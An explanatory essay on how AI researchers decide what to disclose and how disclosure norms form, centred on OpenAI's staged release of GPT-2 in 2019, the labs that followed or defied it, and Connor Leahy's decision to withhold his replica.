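# Setting norms through disclosure decisions in AI research, and weighing this against misuse risk

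## What do AI researchers decide when they disclose their work, and what is a disclosure norm?

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) share their work by writing papers, posting code, releasing finished systems for others to run, or opening a website where anyone can try a system without having a copy. They also hold things back because a competitor might profit, cleaning up code takes time, or they fear that somebody will use the result to do harm. A disclosure decision is the choice of what to share about a piece of research, with whom, when, and with how much publicity. A disclosure norm is a research community's shared expectation about how its members make these decisions, which they follow partly because their colleagues follow it and approve of it.

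### What a team can share separately

A modern AI system is built around a model, which consists largely of weights. These are numbers, often billions of them, that a training program has adjusted until the system does its task well. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model, but a team can keep them private and still share much of its other work. Partnership on AI, a consortium of technology companies, academics and civil society groups, lists research insights, data, models, code and interfaces as things to consider releasing separately, each to its own degree.

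The smallest disclosure is the claim that something can be done, which tells a rival or a criminal that the effort may be worthwhile. A paper adds the method, in as much detail as the researchers choose to give. Researchers also decide which code to release. A script that trains a model on a single graphics processor is much less useful to a malicious person than one that scales up to hundreds. With data, a team can post a small sample, enough for others to check the results but too little to train a competing system. An interface lets people use the model while the weights stay on the developer's computers. Researchers also decide how much to publicize their work. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, point out that researchers do not run a media campaign for every publication; they choose which results to promote and to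 which audience.

Holding back one item does not always protect it. Partnership on AI describes a hypothetical team that decides against full publication but misjudges which parts are safe to publish, and a student rebuilds the whole system from those parts. It therefore helps to consider what each item lets an outsider do. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) groups items by whether they give access to the model itself, help people study its risks (test results, documentation of the training data), or help people rebuild it (the technical paper, the training code and its settings).

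### From full release to silence

Solaiman also describes a six-level gradient of ways to release a model, based on systems that developers announced between 2018 and 2022.

| Level | What people outside the lab get | Example, by its original release |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or an announcement with selected samples | DeepMind's Gopher, Google's Imagen |
| Staged | Smaller versions first, larger ones later | OpenAI's GPT-2 |
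| Hosted | A web page or chat window for putting in requests and reading the output | Midjourney |
| Programming interface (API) | A connection for their own software, sometimes with the option of further training | OpenAI's GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | The weights, but not every component behind them | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | Weights, code, data and documentation | BLOOM, GPT-J |

At the fully closed end, only a small group knows the system exists. Towards the open end, outsiders can audit and study the model, but the developer loses control over what they do with it. A company that runs the model on its own servers can watch for abuse, limit the number of requests and cut users off. It can do none of this once people have the weights on their own machines, where they can also remove safety features such as content filters. At any level short of fully open, a developer may also restrict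 access to selected users, which Solaiman calls gating. Access still spreads beyond those users because people share passwords and pass files to colleagues. Stability AI at first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only as a hosted model, but the weights leaked twelve days later.

Developers can therefore move along the gradient toward openness more easily than they can move back. OpenAI opened a programming interface to its image generator DALL·E 2 seven months after the hosted version, and could later have closed that interface. If it had instead released the model as a downloadable file, it could not have recalled the copies people had made.

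*Beyond Release* (2025) addresses a limit of the gradient, which shows whether a component is available and to whom, but not whether those people can use it. That depends on their resources, how easy the component is to handle and how useful it is once running. A very large model may be free to download but unusable for someone with an ordinary computer. The same obstacle stops a graduate student and a petty criminal, and it shrinks whenever someone writes better software or rents out cheap computing power. An estimate of harm based only on the level of release will not account for this obstacle.

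A team also chooses when to disclose. Partnership on AI describes researchers who wait until protective measures are in place, who name a release date in advance, or who hold a result until some outside event, such as news that another group is about to publish similar work. Computer security has a settled practice called coordinated disclosure, in which a person who finds a software flaw tells the maintainer before telling the public, so that the flaw can be fixed first. AI researchers often cannot copy this practice directly, because there may be no maintainer to tell. For example, the ability to make convincing fake video exploits human eyesight, which no company can patch.

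### The default before 2019

By the late 2010s, machine learning, the branch of AI that trains models on data, had a reputation for openness that was deserved where papers were concerned. Free online repositories such as arXiv had taken over much of the work of subscription journals, and *The Model Openness Framework* (2024) credits this change with helping the field advance. Researchers objected when the publisher of *Nature* announced *Nature Machine Intelligence*, a journal that readers would have to pay for. Whittlestone and Ovadya cite this backlash as a sign of how strong the norm of openness was.

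Researchers shared code less often than papers. For *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026) used a language model to analyze 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences. The share of experimental papers that offered code rose from 13% in 2014 to 69% in 2024. Papers with both open code and open data rose from 11% to 64% over the same decade, and began to outnumber papers with neither only around 2017. So under the open default of 2018, anyone could read a paper, but the code that produced its results was often unavailable. Whittlestone and Ovadya also say that most labs did not routinely publish complete, runnable systems, usually for practical or commercial reasons unrelated to misuse.

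Papers released with code also tended to do better. In *What is the Impact of Releasing Code with Publications?*, Zhou, Brunke and colleagues (2023) looked at NeurIPS, the field's best-known conference, and found that the most-cited 1% of its papers from 2016 to 2020 came with code. In every year from 2016 to 2021, the median paper with code had at least as many citations as the median paper without. Reviewers seem to have liked code too, since Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues (2020) report in *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* that submissions with code to the 2019 conference tended to get higher scores. I would not read either result as proof that sharing code made the difference, because a strong and well-staffed team may both write better papers and have time to tidy its code. Still, a young researcher in 2018 would have concluded that sharing was good for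 a career.

Researchers expected each other to share some components of their work much more than others. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 524 authors from the NeurIPS and ICML conferences in the autumn of 2019, when the dispute over GPT-2 was already under way. Of those who answered each item, 84% said that researchers must always share a high-level description of their methods, but only 22% said the same of the trained model. 59% also agreed that institutions should review the ethical implications of work before publishing it. Only 17% of the people invited took part, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the gap between 84% and 22% is too wide to be explained by who replied. In 2019, a lab that withheld its weights went against a mild preference among researchers, much weaker than the norm it would have broken by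 refusing to explain its method.

### What makes a practice a norm

In *The Grammar of Society*, the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri calls a rule a social norm in a group when enough members know that it exists and which situations it covers, and prefer to follow it as long as they expect enough others to follow it and believe enough others think they should. Some people also need the prospect of praise or punishment. A researcher who stops believing that her colleagues share their code, or that they would mind if she didn't share hers, no longer has the norm as a reason to share, though she may have other reasons.

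A habit lacks this condition. Bicchieri's example is brushing one's teeth, which people do whether or not they expect their neighbours to. A law carries formal penalties, and a legislature can change it by a vote. People enforce norms only informally, with responses from gossip to ostracism, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) says there is no simple way to change one on purpose. A contract binds the people who signed it, such as a researcher who promised in writing not to pass on a model in order to receive it. A company policy binds the staff, and management can rewrite it. Google, for instance, stated in 2019 that it generally seeks to share its research but first reviews the potential for abuse. This policy would have become a norm only if researchers elsewhere had begun to expect such reviews of one another.

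Policies and norms can be hard to separate. In 2019 NeurIPS told authors that it would "expect (but not require)" code with accepted papers that presented experiments with a new algorithm. Pineau and colleagues report that under 50% of accepted papers came with code the year before and about 75% did under the new wording, even though there was no penalty for refusing. Zhou and colleagues credit the conference's programme for a jump of this kind. Coakley and colleagues are more sceptical. They compared the yearly growth of seven good practices at five conferences before and after each conference introduced a checklist or guideline, and growth was faster afterwards in only 15 of the 35 cases, no better than chance. But their method compares the slopes of two trend lines, so it would miss a single jump between 2018 and 2019, which would fall between the lines. Both findings can be right, because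 the wish to share was already spreading before any written policy, and the NeurIPS wording may still have prompted many people to share at once.

A norm can change whether labs share their work. Suppose two labs can each share their code or keep it private. Each would most like to read the other's code while keeping its own private. Its second choice is that both share, its third is that neither does, and its last is to share alone. In this prisoner's dilemma, each lab does better by keeping its code private whatever the other does, so neither shares, although both would prefer that both did. Bicchieri claims that a norm changes the preferences themselves. A lab that expects the other to share, and believes the other thinks it ought to share too, now prefers sharing to taking advantage. Both labs sharing and neither sharing are then stable outcomes, and which one occurs depends on what the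 labs expect of each other. The same reasoning applies to a norm of caution, under which each lab tests a risky model before release provided that its competitors do too.

By this standard, the evidence for a norm of openness before 2019 is good but indirect. Coakley and colleagues counted what people did. Zhang and colleagues asked people what they themselves thought was right, not what they believed their colleagues thought. Geoffrey Brennan and others give a rival account that puts less weight on this difference. They say a norm exists when many members of a group hold the attitude and many know that the others hold it. Neither study measured that knowledge. The backlash against the journal is some evidence of it, because people seldom publicly censure a colleague for breaking a rule they think nobody else cares about.

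### Two effects of one decision

Suppose a university lab has trained a model that imitates a person's voice from a ten-second recording, and must decide whether to post the weights. The direct misuse risk is the expected harm from people who use the posted weights, such as fraudsters who phone a victim in a relative's voice. The counterfactual risk, also called marginal risk, is the part of that harm that would not happen without the posting. The norm effect is the change, good or bad, in what other labs later disclose because of this lab's decision.

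If no comparable model is public and the lab posts the weights without any tests, misuse risk and the effect on norms both count against posting them. Fraudsters gain a tool, and other teams see a respected lab post an untested model and hear no complaint.

Suppose five equally good voice models are already free to download. Releasing a sixth would add almost nothing to fraud, so the lab may go ahead if it considers only direct risk. But another team with a far more dangerous model may notice only that serious researchers release models without testing them. This norm effect is a reason for the lab to test its model first and publish the tests, even though they will protect hardly anyone from this model.

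The norm effect can also favour openness. If the lab withholds its sixth model and cites safety, nobody is safer, and companies may learn that they can cite safety to justify any secrecy that protects a product. Partnership on AI lists this abuse as a possible problem. In another case, the model may be new and somewhat risky, but the lab may worry more about a field in which nobody shares work with the people who build fraud detectors. The norm effect is then a reason to share the model, at least with those people, even though the direct risk is a reason to withhold it.

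A lab engages in norm-setting when it makes a disclosure decision partly to change what others will do in later cases. Solaiman describes something close to this when she writes that carefully releasing today's weaker systems sets a precedent for stronger future ones.

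## Why did OpenAI hold back GPT-2, and who followed its example?

Solaiman had taken part in such a release herself in 2019, when she worked at OpenAI and the company took nine months to publish its language model GPT-2. OpenAI said it delayed because of the risk of misuse, and it also wanted other researchers to rethink how they published. Shevlane, in *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, an Oxford doctoral thesis based on 42 interviews with people in AI research, reports that no other prominent lab was making that argument in public at the time. The release of GPT-2 was therefore the first deliberate attempt, at least by a well-known lab, to set a disclosure norm in AI.

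OpenAI had trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. Given a few lines, it could continue for a page or more. In the best-known sample, GPT-2 was given two sentences about unicorns in the Andes and made up an investigator, Dr. Jorge Pérez of the University of La Paz. It usually took several tries to get a good passage. Still, earlier models such as Google's BERT could not write like this, though they could sort and search text about as well as GPT-2.

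### Four releases in nine months

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI published a paper about GPT-2 and released the smallest of the model's four versions. It withheld the three larger versions, which wrote more coherent text, as well as the training data and code. The sizes below are in parameters, which are effectively the model's weights.

| Date in 2019 | Version released | Published with it |
|---|---|---|
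| 14 February | 124 million parameters | A paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Samples of text from all four versions |
| 20 August | 774 million | A template for sharing agreements and a first report on social effects |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | The final report and code for detecting GPT-2's text |

In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the post announcing GPT-2, OpenAI said people could use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and produce spam or abusive posts in bulk. It called holding back the weights an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It expected that researchers would eventually have to deal with publication norms in some areas, and it hoped to give them a case study. It conceded that others could build the same model, but believed its decision would limit how many organizations did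 so at first and give people more time to discuss the issue.

OpenAI developed its release plan as it went. In February it promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. In May it began to speak of "staged release", in which people would have time to study a smaller model before the company decided about the next. OpenAI also shared the larger versions with selected outsiders. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's final report on the episode, names four partners. Cornell University studied whether readers believed the model's text, the Middlebury Institute studied its use by extremists, and groups at the universities of Oregon and Texas worked on bias and detection. Under the standard agreement, a partner had to send OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it, and OpenAI could block publication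 only for safety reasons.

### What the staff wanted

Some of OpenAI's staff had been thinking about publication before GPT-2 existed. In 2018 they helped to write a report on malicious uses of AI, which raised but did not settle the question of whether researchers should delay or withhold some findings. One of the report's authors told Shevlane that it is easier to talk about publication norms than to do something about them. GPT-2 gave them the opportunity to act. Shevlane describes greater caution about release as a solution that still lacked a problem when GPT-2 presented one that needed solving.

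Staff also worried about the model itself. A senior employee, whom Shevlane calls Cameron, remembered people telling him not to release it before the November 2018 American midterm elections. That winter, Cameron generated fake news about Theresa May and Brexit while at an airport, posted the results for his colleagues, and was startled by how good they had become.

Cameron said OpenAI withheld GPT-2 partly because of possible misuse and partly as "a symbolic thing", a way to do something other than the default. A second member of the policy team also spoke of symbolism. Cameron expected AI progress to keep speeding up. He thought that if researchers did not start changing their norms in 2019, when the idea would seem like a big joke, they would not be ready to change them five years later, when it would be very important. He also expected the reception to be awful.

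OpenAI also wanted to frame the discussion before Google could release a similar model. In January 2019, Google researchers published a post about a related design and listed writing long, realistic articles among its exciting applications. Cameron and his colleagues concluded that Google would release such a model in the usual way.

These recollections come from people who had been heavily criticized and had some reason to present their decision as far-sighted. Cameron was speaking in 2020, after the episode was over. But OpenAI had made the same argument about norms, in milder words, in its February post, so the staff did not invent it afterwards.

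Many researchers disliked the decision, and some thought it was a publicity stunt. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), published the next day on the machine-learning site fast.ai, argues for releasing the model and objects that OpenAI warned of harm "at scale" without saying how large a scale it meant. Another critic pointed out on Twitter that GPT-2 had beaten the previous record on a standard test by 0.8 points, and jokingly asked whether that made it dangerous. Setting a norm of caution is difficult because AI research advances in small steps across many papers. A lab that withholds one model must explain why it chose that one, and the explanation will sound like a boast.

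### The labs that followed

Staged release could work only if others who could build such a model also held theirs back. By August 2019 OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and nobody had yet published a full-size version. The company concluded that coordination was "difficult, but possible". The table lists the main cases of restraint that Shevlane collected and who supplied the reason for each.

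| Lab and date | What it kept back | Reason, and who gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, May 2019 | Its larger GPT-2-style model | Fairness to OpenAI (a Hugging Face interviewee) |
| Facebook and Harvard, June 2019 | A model with 1.4 billion parameters | Risk (Shevlane's reading) |
| Facebook, July 2019 | Pluribus, a poker-playing system | Players could cheat online (a press report) |
| AI21, summer 2019 | The larger versions of its text generator | Respect for colleagues (its own post) |
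| NVIDIA, August 2019 | The weights of Megatron, 8.3 billion parameters | Fear of bad press (Cameron at OpenAI) |
| Google, January 2020 | The weights of a chatbot, 2.6 billion parameters | Safety and bias (its own post) |
| Microsoft, February 2020 | The weights of Turing-NLG, 17 billion parameters | Risks of text generation (Cameron at OpenAI) |

Several of these labs did not share OpenAI's view of the danger. AI21, an Israeli company, wrote that people were overstating the risk of fake news relative to the benefits of better writing tools, and it doubted that anyone could suppress the technology. It still followed OpenAI's schedule, out of respect for colleagues who had thought hard about the issue. Hugging Face was publicly committed to open-source AI, but an employee told Shevlane that releasing a large model would have been unfair after the company had borrowed so much from GPT-2, and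 that they assumed OpenAI would publish its own soon. This is roughly how Bicchieri describes people behaving under a norm. Complying was also easy because the wait would be short.

The evidence about the largest companies is weaker because Shevlane could not get interviews with the researchers behind the Google, Microsoft and Facebook projects. Two of the motives in the table come from Cameron, who worked at OpenAI and may have overestimated its influence. NVIDIA gave up little by withholding Megatron's weights. It sells the chips used to train such models, so it benefited from publishing the training code but had less reason to release a trained model.

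Hugging Face and AI21 followed OpenAI's release schedule while OpenAI was still withholding the full GPT-2. By January 2020, GPT-2 was fully public, but Google and Microsoft still kept larger models private. Their decisions are better evidence that the practice of withholding models continued after the GPT-2 case ended. They are also what one would expect if companies had found a respectable reason to keep expensive models private. The digital rights group EFF had warned in 2019 that large private labs might come to regard OpenAI's conduct as acceptable and publish less.

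Most of the followers were companies, which Shevlane thinks is because corporate labs review papers before publication and can stop one. They also employ lawyers, press officers and sometimes policy staff, whose jobs include worrying about risky releases. University departments have little power to prevent a researcher from publishing. More than half of the papers at ICML 2020, a leading conference, had only academic authors. Nearly 500 organizations contributed to the conference, so a norm adopted by a few companies would have left out most of them.

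### The teams that did not wait

A team from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit lab, took a middle course. In late May 2019 it announced Grover, a family of models similar to GPT-2 and trained on news articles. A user supplied a headline and a web address, and Grover wrote the story. In the team's tests, people found Grover's propaganda more trustworthy than propaganda written by humans.

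The Grover team withheld its largest generator from the public but gave it to researchers who asked by email. It also published the training code, the smaller generators, and detectors of every size for machine-written news. Rowan Zellers, the lead author, thought the greatest danger was keeping such models from researchers, who would then have no defence ready when someone hostile built one. He told Shevlane that he held back the largest version because releasing it might "rub people the wrong way", and he vetted applicants only by looking up their names on Google. Solaiman and colleagues count Grover as a case of others adopting their approach. The timing fits, but Zellers was deferring to his colleagues' feelings about a risk he did not think serious, and anyone with his code and enough money could train the large model.

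Grover's researchers built their own model partly because OpenAI had given them so little access to GPT-2. When they asked to study it, OpenAI offered a middle-sized version through a demonstration page, without the weights or the ability to change how the model selected words. The researchers decided they could not do their work that way.

Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two graduate students in computer science at Brown University, wanted to study GPT-2 but could not get it from OpenAI. They emailed some of its developers for technical advice and got no reply. On 22 August 2019, two days after OpenAI said that nobody had published a full-size version, they published their own replica, OpenGPT-2. It scored slightly below the original on most tests and above the 774-million-parameter version that OpenAI had just released. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had announced a replica in June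 and then decided not to publish it. His replica turned out to be much weaker than he had believed.

In September a team at the software company Salesforce released CTRL, which had 1.6 billion parameters. Critics of OpenAI had said that GPT-2 was too hard to steer to be useful to propagandists, but CTRL let users choose a style, such as that of a Reddit forum about conspiracy theories. The team argued that others needed the model to check its results and prepare defences, and that scientists could not be expected to regulate themselves. Shevlane finds this last argument close to circular, because the researchers gave their inability to hold back as a reason for not doing so.

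Salesforce consulted Partnership on AI before the release. Its staff supplied a list of questions, such as what might make the team regret publication a year later. They did not recommend release and did not think it was their place to recommend anything. Salesforce answered the questions privately and kept its answers confidential. Neither Salesforce nor the Brown students spoke to OpenAI's policy team beforehand.

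All these projects ran on Google's cloud computers, much of the time for free. Google designs and rents out chips that compete with NVIDIA's, and code written for one company's chips takes work to move to the other's. Gokaslan thought Google wanted papers that showed off its chips, because companies that built on the work would then have to rent them. After Leahy's announcement drew a lot of attention, the Google team asked the Brown students to publish quietly. One part of Google was therefore subsidizing copies of GPT-2 a few months before another part withheld a chatbot, citing safety.

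Estimates of what a copy of GPT-2 cost vary widely. Shevlane puts the computing for one full-size model at $25,000 to $50,000, while Salesforce's researchers put it at $250,000. Gokaslan and Cohen used computing worth $500,000, but they trained ten models and the first was the best. Gokaslan believed a patient person could train one for under $10,000. At any of these prices, so many people could afford to make a copy that OpenAI couldn't talk to everyone whose cooperation it needed.

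### Did the delay work?

Shevlane estimates that the policy kept malicious people from getting a model as capable as the full GPT-2 for about four to seven months. The lower figure fits Grover, which was released with loose vetting after nearly four months, and the upper figure fits CTRL. That is a respectable delay for a model that a student could copy with a sponsor's help, but it does not establish that the policy prevented any harm.

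Solaiman and colleagues looked for misuse by watching websites and forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organizing hate movements. They found people discussing how to abuse GPT-2, but saw only a few explicit plans and no sign that those people had the skill to carry them out. They thought press coverage of the February announcement had prompted the discussion, which had declined by mid-May. By November they had seen discussions of spam and phishing, but no code or instructions for either. They could not observe well-funded groups such as state-sponsored ones, and they knew that several governments had experimented with the model.

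Research by OpenAI's partners gave some grounds for the original worry. In a Cornell study, about 66% of readers found hand-picked fake news from the 355-million-parameter version credible, compared with around 75% for the two larger versions, which was statistically similar to the figure for real *New York Times* articles. After the Middlebury group trained GPT-2 further on four collections of extremist writing, the model produced text that matched each ideology fairly consistently. People could have used the model for harm, but there is little sign that anyone tried.

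It is hard to credit the delay with preventing a wave of fake text. If it had been holding abusers back, some should have appeared once full-strength copies were free to download in August and September, but OpenAI had seen none by November. This test is weak, because two or three months is a short time and OpenAI could not watch the people best able to use the model. The wait for the final version probably made the least difference, since a follow-up study at Cornell found a smaller gap in credibility between the two largest models than between the 355-million-parameter and 774-million-parameter versions.

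The delay allowed some research, but not much. In April 2019 one of Cameron's colleagues alarmed him by pointing out that they were far from knowing enough to make good decisions. The four outside partners could do only a limited amount of work. Cohen told MIT Technology Review that withholding the model slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed replication. OpenAI's own experiments give his claim some support. Solaiman and colleagues found that a detector trained on text from a large model also recognized text from smaller ones, while a detector trained on a small model did worse on larger ones. People who build detectors therefore need text from the strongest model available. OpenAI met part of this need in May, when it published about 250,000 samples from each version at each of two settings, but outsiders could not use these to test a model retrained for abuse.

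### Did the norm take hold?

By autumn OpenAI was continuing its staged release largely to establish a norm. In *GPT-2* (2019), the post that announced the final version, OpenAI acknowledged that others had released larger language models since August, but said it had kept to its plan so that the community would have a test case of a full staged release. The last weeks of waiting could hardly have protected anyone, since OpenGPT-2 and CTRL were already public. Cameron admitted to Shevlane that the spread of such models had also contributed to the decision to publish.

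The norm failed as a rule that other researchers should respect a lab's stated delay. The groups OpenAI had talked to followed it for about six months, and then two students and a company ignored it with no evident penalty. When academics disapproved of anyone, it was mostly OpenAI.

A weaker expectation, that teams would explain their decisions, was more widely met. After February 2019, teams that released a large text generator tended to say publicly why they thought it acceptable. Hugging Face published an ethical analysis with its chatbot. Salesforce consulted outsiders and published a separate paper on governance, and the Grover team limited a release that its leader considered safe. Even teams that broke with OpenAI's policy seem to have believed that their colleagues would want reasons, and such beliefs are part of what makes a norm. But Salesforce's consultation also shows that very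 little could be enough to satisfy the expectation.

OpenAI's decision also influenced discussions of review procedures. In March 2019, the Partnership on AI and OpenAI held a dinner where researchers and managers from several labs discussed whether internal reviews should check papers for malicious uses. They did not agree, though one lab leader left keen to explore adding such a check. Peter Eckersley, the partnership's research director, told MIT Technology Review that the staged release had been "a useful experiment" because the debate had shown how many details a lab must get right. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a Stanford report, builds on staged release by proposing that a neutral board choose who gets early access, so that a lab could not punish auditors for unflattering findings.

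For GPT-3 in 2020, OpenAI dropped staged release and sold access through a programming interface. GPT-3 took over 100 times as much computing to train as GPT-2, so fewer people could copy it, and OpenAI depended less on the goodwill of other researchers. OpenAI returned to staged release in 2021 for CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, and learned that people were combining it with other software to generate pictures, a use the staff had not ranked highly. Large companies have continued to announce models without releasing them. Clark reports in *Import AI 377* that Microsoft did so with VALL-E 2, which imitates a voice from a three-second recording. It is impossible to tell how much GPT-2 influenced this, because rising costs and commercial value would have pushed companies the same way.

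Jack Clark, who writes that newsletter, led OpenAI's policy team in 2019 and later moved to Anthropic. He looked back on the decision in a 2024 essay, which Willison (2024) quotes in *GPT-2 five years later*. Clark still believed that well-founded forecasts of AI risk would eventually come true, but he thought that he and others had judged poorly when, on what scale and how severely. He saw this as a big problem when people used such forecasts to justify current policy. He warned against giving governments power that they would not hand back, but stood by OpenAI's original advice that they should monitor the technology. Willison notes that by then anyone could train a model of GPT-2's class for around $20.

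Clark's admission counts more against the forecast of misuse than against the attempt to change norms. Cameron wanted to start early so that researchers would be ready for dangerous models whenever they came, which did not require knowing the date. However, other researchers had to accept GPT-2 as a sensible place to start, and many never did.

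## What is the argument for choosing a disclosure for its effect on norms?

Cameron wanted researchers to start changing their norms before models became dangerous. Set out in full, the argument for choosing a disclosure partly for its effect on norms has five premises:

1. Some later AI research will be much more dangerous to publish than today's.
2. Researchers need years to build a norm about disclosure, so they cannot wait until the dangerous work exists.
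3. A case with low stakes is a cheap place to begin, because mistakes there do little damage.
4. A visible choice by one lab or researcher changes what others do in later cases.
5. The cost of making that choice today is small.

Researchers therefore have a reason to handle today's results the way they would want others to handle more dangerous ones, even when the direct misuse risk alone would not justify doing so. Other considerations may outweigh that reason.

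The argument needs all five premises. If researchers could agree on a norm within a month, they could wait for a dangerous result and agree then. If nobody pays attention to what other labs do, a lab that withholds a model to set an example only deprives people of the model. The premise that the stakes are low is easy to confuse with the premise that other people lose little through the choice itself. The stakes are low if little harm follows when a researcher misjudges the misuse risk. Even then, people can lose a lot when a lab withholds a model, for example if many students want to study it.

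### Where the premises come from

The argument developed in stages during 2018 and 2019. Its premise about danger came from *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), in which Brundage, Avin and colleagues said they expected attempts at malicious use to increase as AI spread and outperformed people at more tasks. Three of the report's 26 authors were at OpenAI, which soon afterwards published a charter saying it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing in the future.

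Brundage and colleagues suggested four alternatives to full openness for further study:

- Researchers in especially sensitive areas could assess the risks of a result before publishing it.
- A central provider could let customers use a system without seeing its technical details, as OpenAI later did with GPT-3.
- Organizations that met standards of security and ethics could share some results only among themselves.
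- AI researchers could borrow practices from other fields whose work has both peaceful and harmful uses, such as biotechnology.

Brundage and colleagues asked whether risk assessment before publication might be premature while few critical systems used AI. They also doubted that restricting code alone could prevent misuse, because some researchers would not comply and well-funded attackers could steal it. But they concluded that uncertainty should not rule out precautions, and they wanted experiments with new forms of openness to begin at once. As a precedent they cited the 1975 Asilomar conference, where Paul Berg and other leading biologists changed what their colleagues did by promoting a moratorium on certain experiments with recombinant DNA. However, they did not recommend withholding a harmless result to set an example.

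After the GPT-2 announcement, others argued that researchers should consider misuse before they built something dangerous. Lowe (2019), in *OpenAI's GPT-2*, wrote that machine learning researchers would eventually produce something that people could use to do harm, and asked whether they should wait until then to decide how to handle such work. *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, an essay in the online magazine The Gradient, conceded that GPT-2 probably wouldn't break the internet but defended OpenAI, arguing that AI research could not progress sustainably unless researchers considered how people might misuse the models they released.

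The clearest statement of the case for starting early comes from Whittlestone and Ovadya, who were trying to explain why researchers disagreed so sharply. A few people may value openness for its own sake and oppose any restriction. Most disagreements, they suggested, come down to three kinds of belief:

- **Risks.** Some people worry most about malicious use. Others worry that secrecy will leave a few rich organizations and countries in control of AI.
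- **Efficacy.** Some people think another group will soon build and release whatever a lab withholds. Others think even a short delay gives defenders time to prepare.
- **Future needs.** Some people expect much more harmful systems soon, and others expect them only after a long time.

Whittlestone and Ovadya wrote that it may be worth starting to build norms now, whether or not current systems need them, if much more harmful systems are likely soon. The effort is worth less if such systems are a long way off. So someone could think GPT-2 was harmless, doubt that OpenAI could keep it from anyone for long, and still want other researchers to respect the delay.

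### Connor Leahy's change of mind

Somebody made that case in June 2019 to Connor Leahy, the student who had copied GPT-2. Leahy told Shevlane that he distrusted authority and had assumed OpenAI was hoarding information out of corporate greed. The secrecy had also made copying the model seem cool. He spent around 200 hours of his vacation on it, using code from OpenAI that he described as about 80% of what he needed.

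Leahy announced his copy in a long essay and said he would release it on 1 July unless someone persuaded him not to. Many people tried, though he thought the majority agreed with him.

Leahy had also emailed OpenAI, and by the next day he was on a call with Jack Clark and some of the researchers who had built GPT-2. Clark explained the misuse concerns in more detail than OpenAI had in public, with examples such as Russian disinformation during the annexation of Crimea. After the call, Leahy thought release would be more harmful than he had believed, but he still leaned towards it.

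Leahy then spoke to Buck Shlegeris, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, which studies how to build superintelligent AI safely. Leahy greatly admired the institute's work. Shlegeris granted that releasing the copy would do little direct harm, because a program that made it easier to produce babble seemed to him a small danger compared with the far more powerful systems that people would build later. He cared more that labs should not feel pressed to release those systems before they were confident of their safety, and he saw the staged release of GPT-2 as an early step towards a norm of taking time.

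Leahy agreed immediately. He thought there was a small chance that GPT-2 would become a case study in how AI researchers set norms, and he did not want to be famous as the first person to defect. He wanted a field in which researchers who were unsure how dangerous something was could ask for more time and get offers of help, instead of the mockery he thought they got in 2019. Six days after his first essay, he announced that he would keep the model to himself, although he still stood by most of what he had said about the risks of GPT-2.

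By then he knew that his copy was poor. On one standard test of predicting text from Wikipedia, where a lower score is better, GPT-2 scored 18.67 and the copy 43.79. Leahy doubted his copy was even as dangerous as the smallest GPT-2, which anyone could already download. He worried slightly that someone might save computing time by using it as the starting point for a better model. He said that, if anything, he was tempted to release it because it had failed. He called his decision not to release it mostly symbolic, a signal that he was willing to cooperate before somebody succeeded in building a dangerous model.

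This makes the case an unusually clean test of the argument. Even when Leahy thought the copy was good, the misuse risk was too small to persuade him to withhold the model, and that risk had almost vanished by the time he announced his decision. The effect on norms was nearly the only remaining reason to withhold it, and he found that reason sufficient.

### Was it about status?

Some people who discussed the reversal online were less impressed. Leahy had written thousands of words about the importance of a model that then failed, which must have been embarrassing. One commenter suggested that writing a second essay to explain his refusal to release it on principle was the best option for his reputation, and that Leahy may not have noticed this motive. The commenter also thought that respectful attention from well-known people had made him receptive, and that he would have released the model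 out of spite if anonymous strangers had made the same argument with insults.

Another commenter replied that status did not explain the order of events. OpenAI, the most prestigious party involved, had already given Leahy an hour of friendly attention, but he changed his decision later, after hearing a different argument. He had also read every reply and answered many seriously, including some that were mostly sarcastic. The commenter accepted that Leahy probably had several motives, and admitted forming a view of the case while believing that the copy was as good as the original.

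They also disagreed about whether announcing the release in public with a deadline was cooperative. The sceptic thought Leahy should have written to OpenAI privately and given it time to answer. The defender pointed out that the public essay brought in Shlegeris, who confirmed that he would not otherwise have spoken to Leahy.

Status probably played a part in Leahy's decision, since he said that he did not want to be famous for defecting. This doesn't weaken the argument, because people often follow norms to earn approval or avoid blame, and a norm of caution would have to work partly in this way. But it does make his case weaker evidence of how other researchers would respond, since he heard the argument from someone at an institute he admired and gave up very little by withholding a failed model. A researcher with a working model and a paper to publish has more to lose, and the two Brown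 students, who had a working model, released it in August.

### The same argument for openness and for giving reasons

Shlegeris wanted a norm of caution, but the five premises do not support caution over any other norm. The table shows how someone could use them to argue for three different norms.

| | Caution | Openness | Giving public reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| What could go wrong later | People misuse a powerful model | A few companies control powerful models that outsiders cannot check | Labs cite safety to hide whatever they like |
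| A cheap example to set now | Delay a fairly harmless model | Release a fairly harmless model | Explain a minor decision in detail |
| What it costs now | Outsiders cannot study the model | Some people misuse the model | Staff spend time on it, and rivals may learn something |

Machine learning's openness was partly the result of norm-setting. Crootof (2019) says in *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms* that early leaders of the field consciously created the expectation that researchers would share their advances. Someone who wants to preserve that expectation has a reason to publish even a result that few people need, because each decision to withhold a result makes the next one easier.

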